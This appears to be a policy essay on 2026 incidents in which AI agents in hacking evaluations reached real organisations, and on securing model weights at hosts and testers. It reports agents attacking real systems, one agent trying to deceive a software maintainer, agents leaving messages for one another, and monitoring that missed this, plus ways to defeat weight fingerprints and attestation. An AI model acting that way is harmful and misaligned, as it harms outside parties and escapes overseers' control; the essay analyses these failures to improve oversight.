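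Claude Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs after noting in its reasoning that the target was real. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then concluded again that everything was simulated. An unreleased research model got into its target, then stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns against drawing much from three cases that were not a controlled comparison.

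The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. Similarly, the owner of example.com learned about CrossCert's certificates from somebody else.

Anthropic started its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and had identified the three incidents by the next. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in its transcripts for about three months and took two days to find. Random sampling would have been a poor way of finding it sooner. If Anthropic had read 3% of the runs, the share that the Baseline Requirements set for certificates, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been

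$$1 - 0.97^6 \approx 17\%.$$

Searching every transcript for signs of outside contact works much better, and software can do most of it. Symantec likewise kept a log of CrossCert's overrides, but nobody reviewed it.

Anthropic told Irregular what it had found on 27 July. The contractor thus learned of the fault from a customer. It then told the other developers that had used the same tests, and each disclosed its part separately. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) traces the sequence, which ended with Google.

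| Disclosure | Model | Who ran the test | How the disclosing party divided the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 July | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and a research model | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | A misunderstanding between the two companies; Anthropic would make the fixes as if it alone were responsible |
| AISI, by 4 August | Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI | Partly its own design and monitoring, partly the agents' behaviour |
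| OpenAI, 4 August | OpenAI models | Irregular | An error in the testing environment; OpenAI would also review its own terms for testers |
| Meta, 5 August | Muse Spark | Irregular | An error by Irregular |
| Google, 18 September | Gemini | Irregular | Irregular's error in the set-up; Google says its own safeguards worked |

OpenAI (2026) wrote that on 29 July Irregular told it a model had attacked a real website because the site had the same name as the fictional target. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and sets rules for isolation, monitoring and stopping a test. It would also set up clearer procedures for reporting incidents. These are basic terms for any contract of this kind, and OpenAI's plan to review them implies that at least some had been loose.

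Meta confirmed its case a day later. Its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent testing company Meta uses" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The statement is accurate as far as anyone knows, but it leaves out that Meta had chosen the tester and supplied the model. The company promised a full retrospective once it had the facts, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Katie Moussouris, a security expert, told Osmonbekov she was surprised that none of the three developers had been watching such tests as they ran.

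Google had known since late July that Gemini had got into three companies' systems in May. It confirmed this only after a Wall Street Journal report, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Heather Adkins, who runs security engineering at Google, said the model had stopped in all three cases and that Google had made sure the companies knew. Google had also notified the authorities. It told reporters it had not needed to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

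That defence is only partly convincing. Google had told the people directly affected, and three other developers had described the fault in Irregular's tests before Google spoke publicly. But Gemini stopped only after it had entered the systems, so the barrier meant to keep it out had failed. If the last safeguard is the model stopping itself, other developers and the public have good reason to want to know how often they are relying on it.

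### Whose mistake it was

Anthropic describes what went wrong as both a "misconfiguration" and a "misunderstanding". A misconfiguration is a technical error by whoever set up the machines. A misunderstanding means that the two companies had different ideas of how the test was supposed to work, in which case both are at fault. Irregular writes that internet access was made available unintentionally, but also that controlled access is sometimes essential for a realistic test. Its remedies include a clearer process for agreeing with customers on the set-up and assumptions of each test, "to prevent future misunderstandings". This suggests that the parties had no reliable shared record of whether a given test should be sealed. Nobody has published the contracts or the settings, so it remains unclear who was at fault.

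Irregular's account is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's on the number of faults. Irregular describes all the disclosures as one issue, which "originated from a single evaluation scenario", while Anthropic writes that its three incidents came from three different fictional scenarios. The most likely explanation is that Irregular was thinking mainly of the scenario with the problematic company name, which several customers shared, and that the open internet connection was a wider problem. Irregular's promise to recheck invented company names before each run would fix only the first problem, but Semafor reports that it has since cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests, which fixes the second.

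Irregular has a partial excuse for not noticing the incidents. Models in a hacking test constantly do suspicious things that set off ordinary alarms, and the real incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. Symantec made a similar point about its own flags, most of which were false alarms. The excuse is weaker for a test that is supposed to be sealed than for one that allows internet access, because any traffic leaving a sealed environment is a fault and can trigger an alarm regardless of what the model is doing.

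Woodward, a critic quoted by the cybersecurity news site The Record, objected that Irregular's post gave no dates, named no one responsible for the fixes and gave no criteria for checking them. He said that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." The post's incident rate can be checked against Anthropic's figure of six in 141,006, and the two agree, but only Irregular and its customers have the records behind either figure.

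CrossCert did routine work for Symantec, but developers hire Irregular to find out what their models can do without restrictions, which is inherently dangerous work. Irregular also served at least four of the largest developers, so one faulty environment caused incidents involving four developers' models. The headlines in August and September were mostly about Claude, Gemini and Meta's model rather than Irregular, much as CrossCert's certificates carried only Symantec's name.

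### The UK institute's own test

AISI's incident happened while the institute was comparing two simulated networks by having agents attack them. Irregular was not involved. AISI ran seven models 122 times in all, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. It had deliberately given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 runs. These figures probably overstate the difference between the models, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts for others to use, and later agents found them. OpenAI says its model also used something another developer's agent had left behind.

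In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive a maintainer of a public software project, who rejected its proposal. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but conceded that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being alert.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the actions began, and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August. OpenAI's account gives no sign that it had noticed anything before then. A developer that switches off its safeguards for a tester may also lose its best means of noticing trouble. Anthropic confirms that the models in Irregular's tests ran without the classifiers or its usual monitoring.

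AISI was more open about its faults than any of the developers that blamed a contractor. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Its monitoring was general and not built to watch a test in progress. Some prompts wrongly led agents to believe the task could not be solved within its limits, and AISI had never told the agents not to deceive people or how they were allowed to use the internet. It said these errors did not fully explain the agents' behavior, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

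AISI already used finer network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to this kind. It also plans to watch tests as they run and audit past ones for similar behaviour it may have missed. METR is to review the incident independently, although the two were still settling the scope when AISI published.

Irregular's environment had a connection that its customers believed was closed, while AISI had an open connection that it underestimated. Neither failure involved the theft or loss of a model.

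### The case for deeper access and the security case against it

The summer's incidents support giving outsiders more than query access. Anthropic's transcripts held the evidence from April, and an evaluator with the right to read them might have found it before July. Companies also disclosed very different amounts about the same fault, from Anthropic's detailed account to the few sentences Google gave reporters, and only someone with access to the records could tell whether these accounts were complete.

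A further reason, which AISI gives at the end of its report, is that capable agents working inside a laboratory may cause harm before any release. A tester who only sends questions to a finished model learns nothing about how the company's own staff and agents use it. Some questions also require the tester to work more closely with the model. For example, a model that refuses a task can look the same from outside as one that can't do it, and one way to tell them apart is to train the model a little further and see whether the ability appears.

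The security objection is that every added person or machine with access is another way for the weights to leak. The objection is strongest against giving testers their own copies, because nobody can recall weights that a thief has copied. AISI could disable its own staff's access to the most capable models within an hour of an alarm, and a developer can close a tester's account just as quickly. Anthropic says it requires two people to approve access to its model environments, checks each user individually and demands more than one proof of identity. A tester with its own copy would have to reproduce these controls. Government testers raise another worry, that a state might use a model that is good at hacking for its own purposes.

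The incidents add less to the security case than they seem to. They show that two testers with good reputations had gaps in containment and monitoring, and it would be odd to give weights to an organisation that could not say for certain whether its test machines were online. But containing an agent is a different task from keeping out a thief. AISI reports that no agent tried to break into its other systems, and Anthropic reports that the tests ran separately from its sensitive systems.

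Evaluators can get most of the benefits of deeper access without holding a model's weights. They can read transcripts, question staff, and even train or examine a model on the developer's own machines, under the developer's own controls. Embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company, are attractive for this reason. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to accept such evaluators without waiting for its competitors. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment.

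Embedding evaluators with the developer is easier to secure than giving them a copy of the weights, but it makes their independence harder to protect. The developer controls the building, the accounts and the logs, so it can decide what evaluators see unless the agreement says otherwise. Symantec's auditors depended on its management in a similar way. The value of the two pledges therefore depends on whether their terms let evaluators choose which records to read and publish without permission, and on who can dismiss the evaluators.

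The European Commission's powers do not depend on a pledge. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model to investigate serious risks across the EU, or to check whether the developer is complying when the information it has requested is insufficient. It can demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

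The article does not mention weights, but its wording is broad enough that the Commission might ask for more than the ability to query a model. A developer would probably reply that an examination on the developer's premises serves the same purpose. The Commission may also appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. If it used a private contractor, it would be delegating the work, as the developers did with Irregular, and would need its own way to check whether the contractor's test machines were sealed.

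## Controls that do not rely on a partner's word

Symantec learned what its partners were doing mainly from the partners and from auditors the partners had hired. A company can rely less on such assurances by bringing the work back in-house, marking each partner's output, using records that outsiders can read, or building limits into the machines. Lawmakers can also require outside checks. Most of these controls protect weights less well than they protect certificates, because a certificate is useless until a browser accepts it and a stolen model needs no such approval.

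### Taking the work back

When Symantec ended its RA program in 2017, its own staff took over all the checks. If they had done the checks from the start, CrossCert's managers could not have told anyone to override a flag, and the trial certificates would probably never have existed. The improper certificates of 2015 would still have existed, because Symantec's own employees issued them.

The browser makers and CAs then made part of this remedy compulsory. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 204* passed on 11 July 2017 with votes from twelve CAs and four browser makers and none against. It took effect on 11 August as version 1.4.9 of the Baseline Requirements. Until then a CA could delegate any of the checks on an applicant, but it now has to check for itself who controls a domain name or IP address.

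Gervase Markham of Mozilla proposed the ballot because the rules did not always require an audit of delegated checks, and when an audit did take place, the report might never reach the browser makers. The audit rules needed fixing too, but he thought the domain check was important enough to take out of partners' hands at once. Certsuperior's bad audit illustrates the reporting problem, since Mozilla learned of it only during the 2017 investigation.

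The ban on delegating domain validation kept one exception. Large companies often approve certificates for their own subdomains, and Ryan Sleevi warned that an early draft would have stopped them. Markham (2017), in *Forbid DTPs from doing Domain/IP Ownership Validation ballot draft (2)*, answered that he did not intend this. Under the current rules, a CA that has verified example.com can let its owner approve mail.example.com, but must confirm that each requested name falls under the verified domain. This delegation is fairly safe because the company can harm only itself, whereas CrossCert could approve certificates for anyone's domain.

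The ballot's definitions also leave a gap. An outsider whose work falls within the CA's own audits does not count as a delegated third party, so the ban does not literally apply to it. CrossCert would have fallen outside the ban if Symantec's auditor had examined its work, though someone independent of CrossCert would then at least have checked it.

It is also hard to say when a CA is doing a check itself. If it sends its domain lookups to another company's server, it is relying on that company's answer. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC070* (2024) was meant to settle such cases. All 28 CAs and all four browser makers that voted supported it, but the Forum later declared at a meeting that the ballot had failed. The ballot would also have restricted delegation of the lookup that reads a domain owner's list of permitted CAs. The Forum has barred CAs from delegating that lookup since 15 March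 2026.

To take its weights back from partners, a developer would have to run its models only on its own machines, which means building data centres and giving up customers who buy through the clouds. It could go part of the way by renting machines from a cloud company and building its own service on them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) distinguishes this arrangement from one in which the cloud company runs the model itself. With rented machines, the developer's staff take back daily operation, but the cloud company still controls the building.

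Testing is easier to bring in-house, because a developer can build the test environment itself instead of relying on a contractor such as Irregular. A cheaper option is for the developer to have its own software try to reach an outside address before each run and cancel the run if the attempt succeeds.

### Marking each partner's output

If CrossCert had issued certificates from its own subordinate CA, browser makers could have blocked CrossCert alone, though this would not have prevented any bad certificates. CrossCert could not have removed that CA's name from a certificate, because any change breaks the signature and browsers then reject the certificate.

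A developer can mark weights by giving each partner a slightly different copy. Suppose the model has $N$ weights $w_i$. For one partner, the developer uses a secret key to generate a random sign $r_i$ (plus or minus one) for each weight, and hands over $w_i + \varepsilon r_i$, where $\varepsilon$ is too small to affect the answers. If a suspicious copy $w'_i$ turns up, the developer computes

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,(w'_i - w_i).$$

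If the copy came from this partner, $S$ is close to $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, the random signs cancel out and $S$ is close to zero.

Now suppose the thief has altered the copy to hide its origin, without knowing the signs. If the typical size of the changes is $\sigma$, they add random error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$ to $S$, so the mark stands out from the error by a factor of

$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{N}}{\sigma}.$$

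If a model has a billion weights and the mark is a thousand times smaller than the thief's changes, the mark's signal is about 32 times the noise, which leaves practically no chance of a false match. Two partners who averaged their copies would halve each mark, but both would still be easy to find.

A thief can do better than make random changes. Units within a network layer can swap places without affecting the network's answers, so a thief can shuffle them, and the developer must undo the shuffle before subtracting. The thief can also use the stolen model to write training examples for a new model that contains none of the marked weights. The calculation assumes that the developer has the thief's file, but a thief who runs the model on a private server exposes only its answers.

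In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Uchida and colleagues hid a message in the weights of image-recognition networks and recovered all of it after removing 65% of the weights. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), Xu and colleagues trained eleven language models to give a set reply to a secret prompt, so the owner can check a suspected copy just by querying it. The mark survived further training. But in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and colleagues tested ten schemes against a host that was actively trying to evade them, and defeated all ten while keeping the model useful. For example, a host can screen out replies that look odd.

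Marks on weights work well against a careless thief but poorly against a capable one who controls the machine. They may still deter a host, since it cannot be sure it has removed a mark it has never seen. No frontier developer has announced that it gives each partner a distinct copy, though one that did would have some reason to keep it quiet.

### Public records and private logs

Certificate Transparency exposed CrossCert because Chrome could refuse certificates that were missing from the logs. A log is complete only if someone has a reason to make the entries, and browsers gave CAs that reason. A dishonest CA could still leave a certificate out of the logs, but it would be of little use against people whose browsers require proof of logging.

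Copying weights leaves no such trace, because a thief can use the copy without anyone else's software having to accept it. A public log of authorised copies is possible and would at least let outsiders see how many companies hold a model, but it would not include stolen copies.

Private logs are more useful. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that a developer store its weights encrypted and log every use of the decryption key. For particularly dangerous models, they suggest keeping the key service offline until a machine needs it, so that an unexpected request stands out. The developer can then compare the number of times the service released the key with the number of machines the host reports starting. If the host reports 1,000 starts in a month and the service released the key 1,001 times, the extra release needs an explanation.

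Such a log would record when the key was released and to which machine, but not what happened to the weights after decryption, including whether someone copied them from the machine's memory. A host that keeps the only copy of the log can edit it, which was one of Oliver Habryka's objections to relying on cloud companies' records. The developer can guard against this with the technique that CT logs use. If the developer regularly receives the top value of a hash tree built from the entries, the host cannot change old entries unnoticed. But the host could still leave a key release out of the log when it happens.

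Someone must also read the log, as nobody at Symantec did with CrossCert's overrides.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company's classifiers work consistently across all environments, including partners', and that its later monitoring of conversations also covers them all, "with some technical implementation differences". Yet AWS states that model developers cannot see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts. Both statements can be true if the monitoring runs inside Amazon's accounts and reports only limited results to Anthropic, or if Amazon operates it. In either case, Anthropic would learn about misuse on Bedrock partly through Amazon.

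### Encrypted weights and attested machines

The simplest hardware control limits the speed of the outgoing connection. Text answers are small, so a server needs little outgoing capacity to serve customers. At one megabyte per second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about eleven and a half days, which gives the developer time to notice. Anthropic listed such limits among its protections in May 2025, along with a rule that two people must approve access. Neither helps against a person who can remove a disk or control the network equipment.

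Confidential computing, which Google uses for Gemini on customers' servers, is meant to handle that case. The program runs in a sealed area of the machine that even the operating system cannot read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a developer could use it to put a model on a machine whose owner it does not trust. (Pattern Labs has since become Irregular, the contractor whose test environments failed in 2026, and Irregular presents the paper as its own work with Anthropic.) The procedure runs roughly as follows:

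1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the host only the encrypted files.
2. The developer and the host agree on a small program that loads the model, runs it and does nothing else. Both read its source code. Each builds the program separately and compares the results, so neither can slip anything in.
3. When the host's machine starts, a security chip computes hashes of the start-up process, the operating system and the program. These are the machine's measurements.
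4. The program creates a temporary pair of keys. The hardware signs a document that contains the measurements and the temporary public key. This step is called attestation.
5. A key service, which holds the key to the weights, checks the signature and compares the measurements with the approved values.
6. If they match, the service encrypts the key with the temporary public key and sends it back, so only that program can read it.
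7. The program decrypts the weights inside the sealed area and starts answering questions.

Step 5 resembles a browser's certificate check. The key service trusts the hardware maker as a browser trusts a root CA, and the protection fails if someone obtains the hardware's signing key.

The closest counterpart at Symantec would have been a signing machine that required proof before it signed. Symantec's final scan was a weak version of this because it checked only the form of a request. A machine that directly checked whether the applicant controlled the domain would have refused the four certificates for example.com. It might have approved most of the 93 from the trial service, whose applicants probably did control their domains. This kind of control would have suited UniCredit better, because Symantec could have required the bank's machine to request its signing key again every day, then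 refused the next request once the bank's right to issue ended.

The position of the key service decides how much the developer still has to trust the host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three positions.

| Where the key service runs | Advantage | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The host's own cloud service, in the developer's account | Convenient, with built-in support for attestation | The host can bypass the rules, and an intruder in the developer's account can change them |
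| A machine that belongs to the developer | The host cannot change the rules | The developer must build it securely and protect its connection to the host |
| Inside the sealed area on the host's machine | The key never leaves the sealed area | Difficult to build, and everything depends on the hardware |

With the first option, anyone who took over the developer's administrator account could gain access to the key by making a small edit to its rules. The host could get access without the edit because it runs the service. The paper concludes that the assurance fails if anyone but the developer holds the key and only software rules protect it.

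Old software causes a problem similar to that of an old subordinate CA. If the developer replaces an approved program because of a flaw but forgets to remove the old version's measurements from the approved list, an attacker can start the flawed version, pass attestation and use the flaw to take the weights. The key service has to stop accepting a version as soon as the developer retires it.

The chips that run AI models complicate the scheme because the weights must travel between them and a separate main processor. Some, such as Nvidia's H100, can decrypt data inside the chip. Others need the main processor to extend its sealed area to them, which the paper calls "not airtight". Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by the newsletter writer elsiejang1, reports that Google's TPU chips did not yet support confidential computing,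 and argues that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that runs them. It was written some time after November 2025, and Google may have added support since.

The scheme could also protect a developer's safeguards. The key service releases the key only to the approved program, so if the developer builds its classifiers into that program, the host cannot run the model without them. The developer could separately choose to use the same hardware to hide customers' prompts from everyone, including itself, but it would then have to monitor for misuse inside the sealed area too.

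### Amazon's Mantle

In June 2025, Anthropic said it was "researching and building" confidential inference. The most detailed public account of a similar system at one of its hosts came from Amazon that December, a month after Habryka's post. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes the engine that runs models on Bedrock. AWS says its staff cannot sign in to the machines because Mantle has no remote login tools or serial consoles. Mantle accepts only software updates with valid signatures, and the parts that handle weights and prompts run on machines whose measurements a security chip has signed.

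AWS had made that attestation available to its own customers in September 2025, including for machines with AI chips (AWS, 2025). According to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, all models on Bedrock now benefit from Mantle's design, which would include Claude.

This weakens Habryka's assumption that hosts had probably taken no special precautions, at least for Amazon. A technician with a grudge would have a much harder time stealing Claude from Mantle than from an ordinary server. AWS promises that its staff have no technical means of accessing "customer data", such as prompts and answers. It doesn't explicitly extend that promise to weights, although a person who cannot sign in to a machine cannot easily copy anything from it. In a later post, *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, AWS says Mantle protects weights as well.

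A theft ordered by Amazon itself would be harder to prevent, because Amazon designs the security chip, writes the engine, signs the updates and owns the accounts. AWS doesn't describe giving developers the signed measurements or letting them hold the key to their weights. Without at least one of these, Anthropic has to take Amazon's word that the approved software is what both companies think it is. An executive with enough authority could have staff approve an update that copied the weights out, and the signature would be valid. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make the general point that a developer cannot be sure about a program the host has built on its own.

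In 2023, before Mantle existed, the security firm NCC Group reviewed AWS's claims about Nitro, the underlying system that keeps staff out of its servers. AWS also writes its limits on staff access into its customer agreement and service terms, so a breach would have legal consequences, but only if Anthropic found out.

### What physical access still allows

Confidential computing is weakest against a person who can open the machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list physical attacks among the risks that come with the hardware. In a cold boot attack, for example, an attacker cuts the power and reads the memory chips before their contents fade. Encrypting the memory makes this much harder, but researchers have found ways around the encryption.

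In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device from parts that cost less than $1,000, placed it between a server's memory and its main board, and watched the encrypted traffic. On the Intel and AMD processors they tested, the same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted value, and from these repetitions they worked out the hardware's secret attestation keys.

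An attacker with such a key can forge the signed document in step 4 on an unprotected machine. The key service will then send them the key to the weights, so they don't have to break into the sealed area. The researchers did not test Amazon's Nitro, which has a different design, so the result does not carry over to it directly. Intel and AMD generally don't promise that their products will stop physical attacks. A cloud host is best placed to carry one out because it owns the machines and controls who enters the building.

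In its 2024 report on securing model weights, RAND already required that the sealed environment resist physical attack and that the key never leave it. These requirements applied to its two highest security levels, which are meant to withstand the most capable institutions and states. Since then Pattern Labs and Anthropic have worked out much of the design, and Amazon has deployed part of it. Resistance to physical attack is still the hardest requirement to meet. A developer can compensate with cameras, seals on the machines and its own people on site, but it then has to trust whoever guards the building.

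### What the law requires

Browser makers' rules, not laws, required Symantec's partners to undergo audits. The partners chose and paid their auditors, which let CrossCert narrow the scope of its audit. A law could have set the scope and required that the report go to a regulator, and Mozilla would then have known about Certsuperior in 2016. The laws on frontier AI do not yet include both requirements for model weights.

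In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its "physical infrastructure". The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed it, while Meta refused. Developers who sign must set a security goal that specifies which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. An earlier draft referred to the third of RAND's five security levels, but the final text gives developers more freedom.

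The Code's detailed measures come close to the controls above. They include:

- a register of every device and location that stores the weights;
- encryption of the weights in storage and in transit, and confidential computing where appropriate;
- background checks on staff and contractors who could gain access to the weights;
- independent external reviews of security, as appropriate.

A signatory may use different measures if they achieve the same aims.

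A register of every location would presumably have to list a host's data centres, so the developer's duty extends to its partners. The partners have no duty of their own for a model that somebody else developed. Microsoft's signature covers Microsoft's models and does not make it answerable to the Commission for how it stores Claude. Symantec was in a similar position to the developer, since it remained responsible for checks it had delegated, but a regulator can now ask for the register and compare it with what the host says. The external reviews are weaker, because the developer picks the reviewer and an examination of Amazon's machines would need Amazon's consent.

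California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model using more than a set amount of computation. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that describes how they protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". This wording covers a technician at a hosting company whether or not the technician counts as an insider. "Unreleased" most naturally describes weights that the developer has not published, which would include Claude's, but a developer could argue that it means models not yet on sale.

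The state does not set a minimum standard, so a developer that described modest protections and kept to them would comply. The developer must describe how it uses outside parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law does not require it to hire an auditor. A host has these duties only if it has trained such a model itself, and then only for its own models.

A theft also might not become public. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but unauthorised access to weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a host copied a model and used it to improve its own models, the developer would not have to report the theft as unauthorised access, even if it found out.
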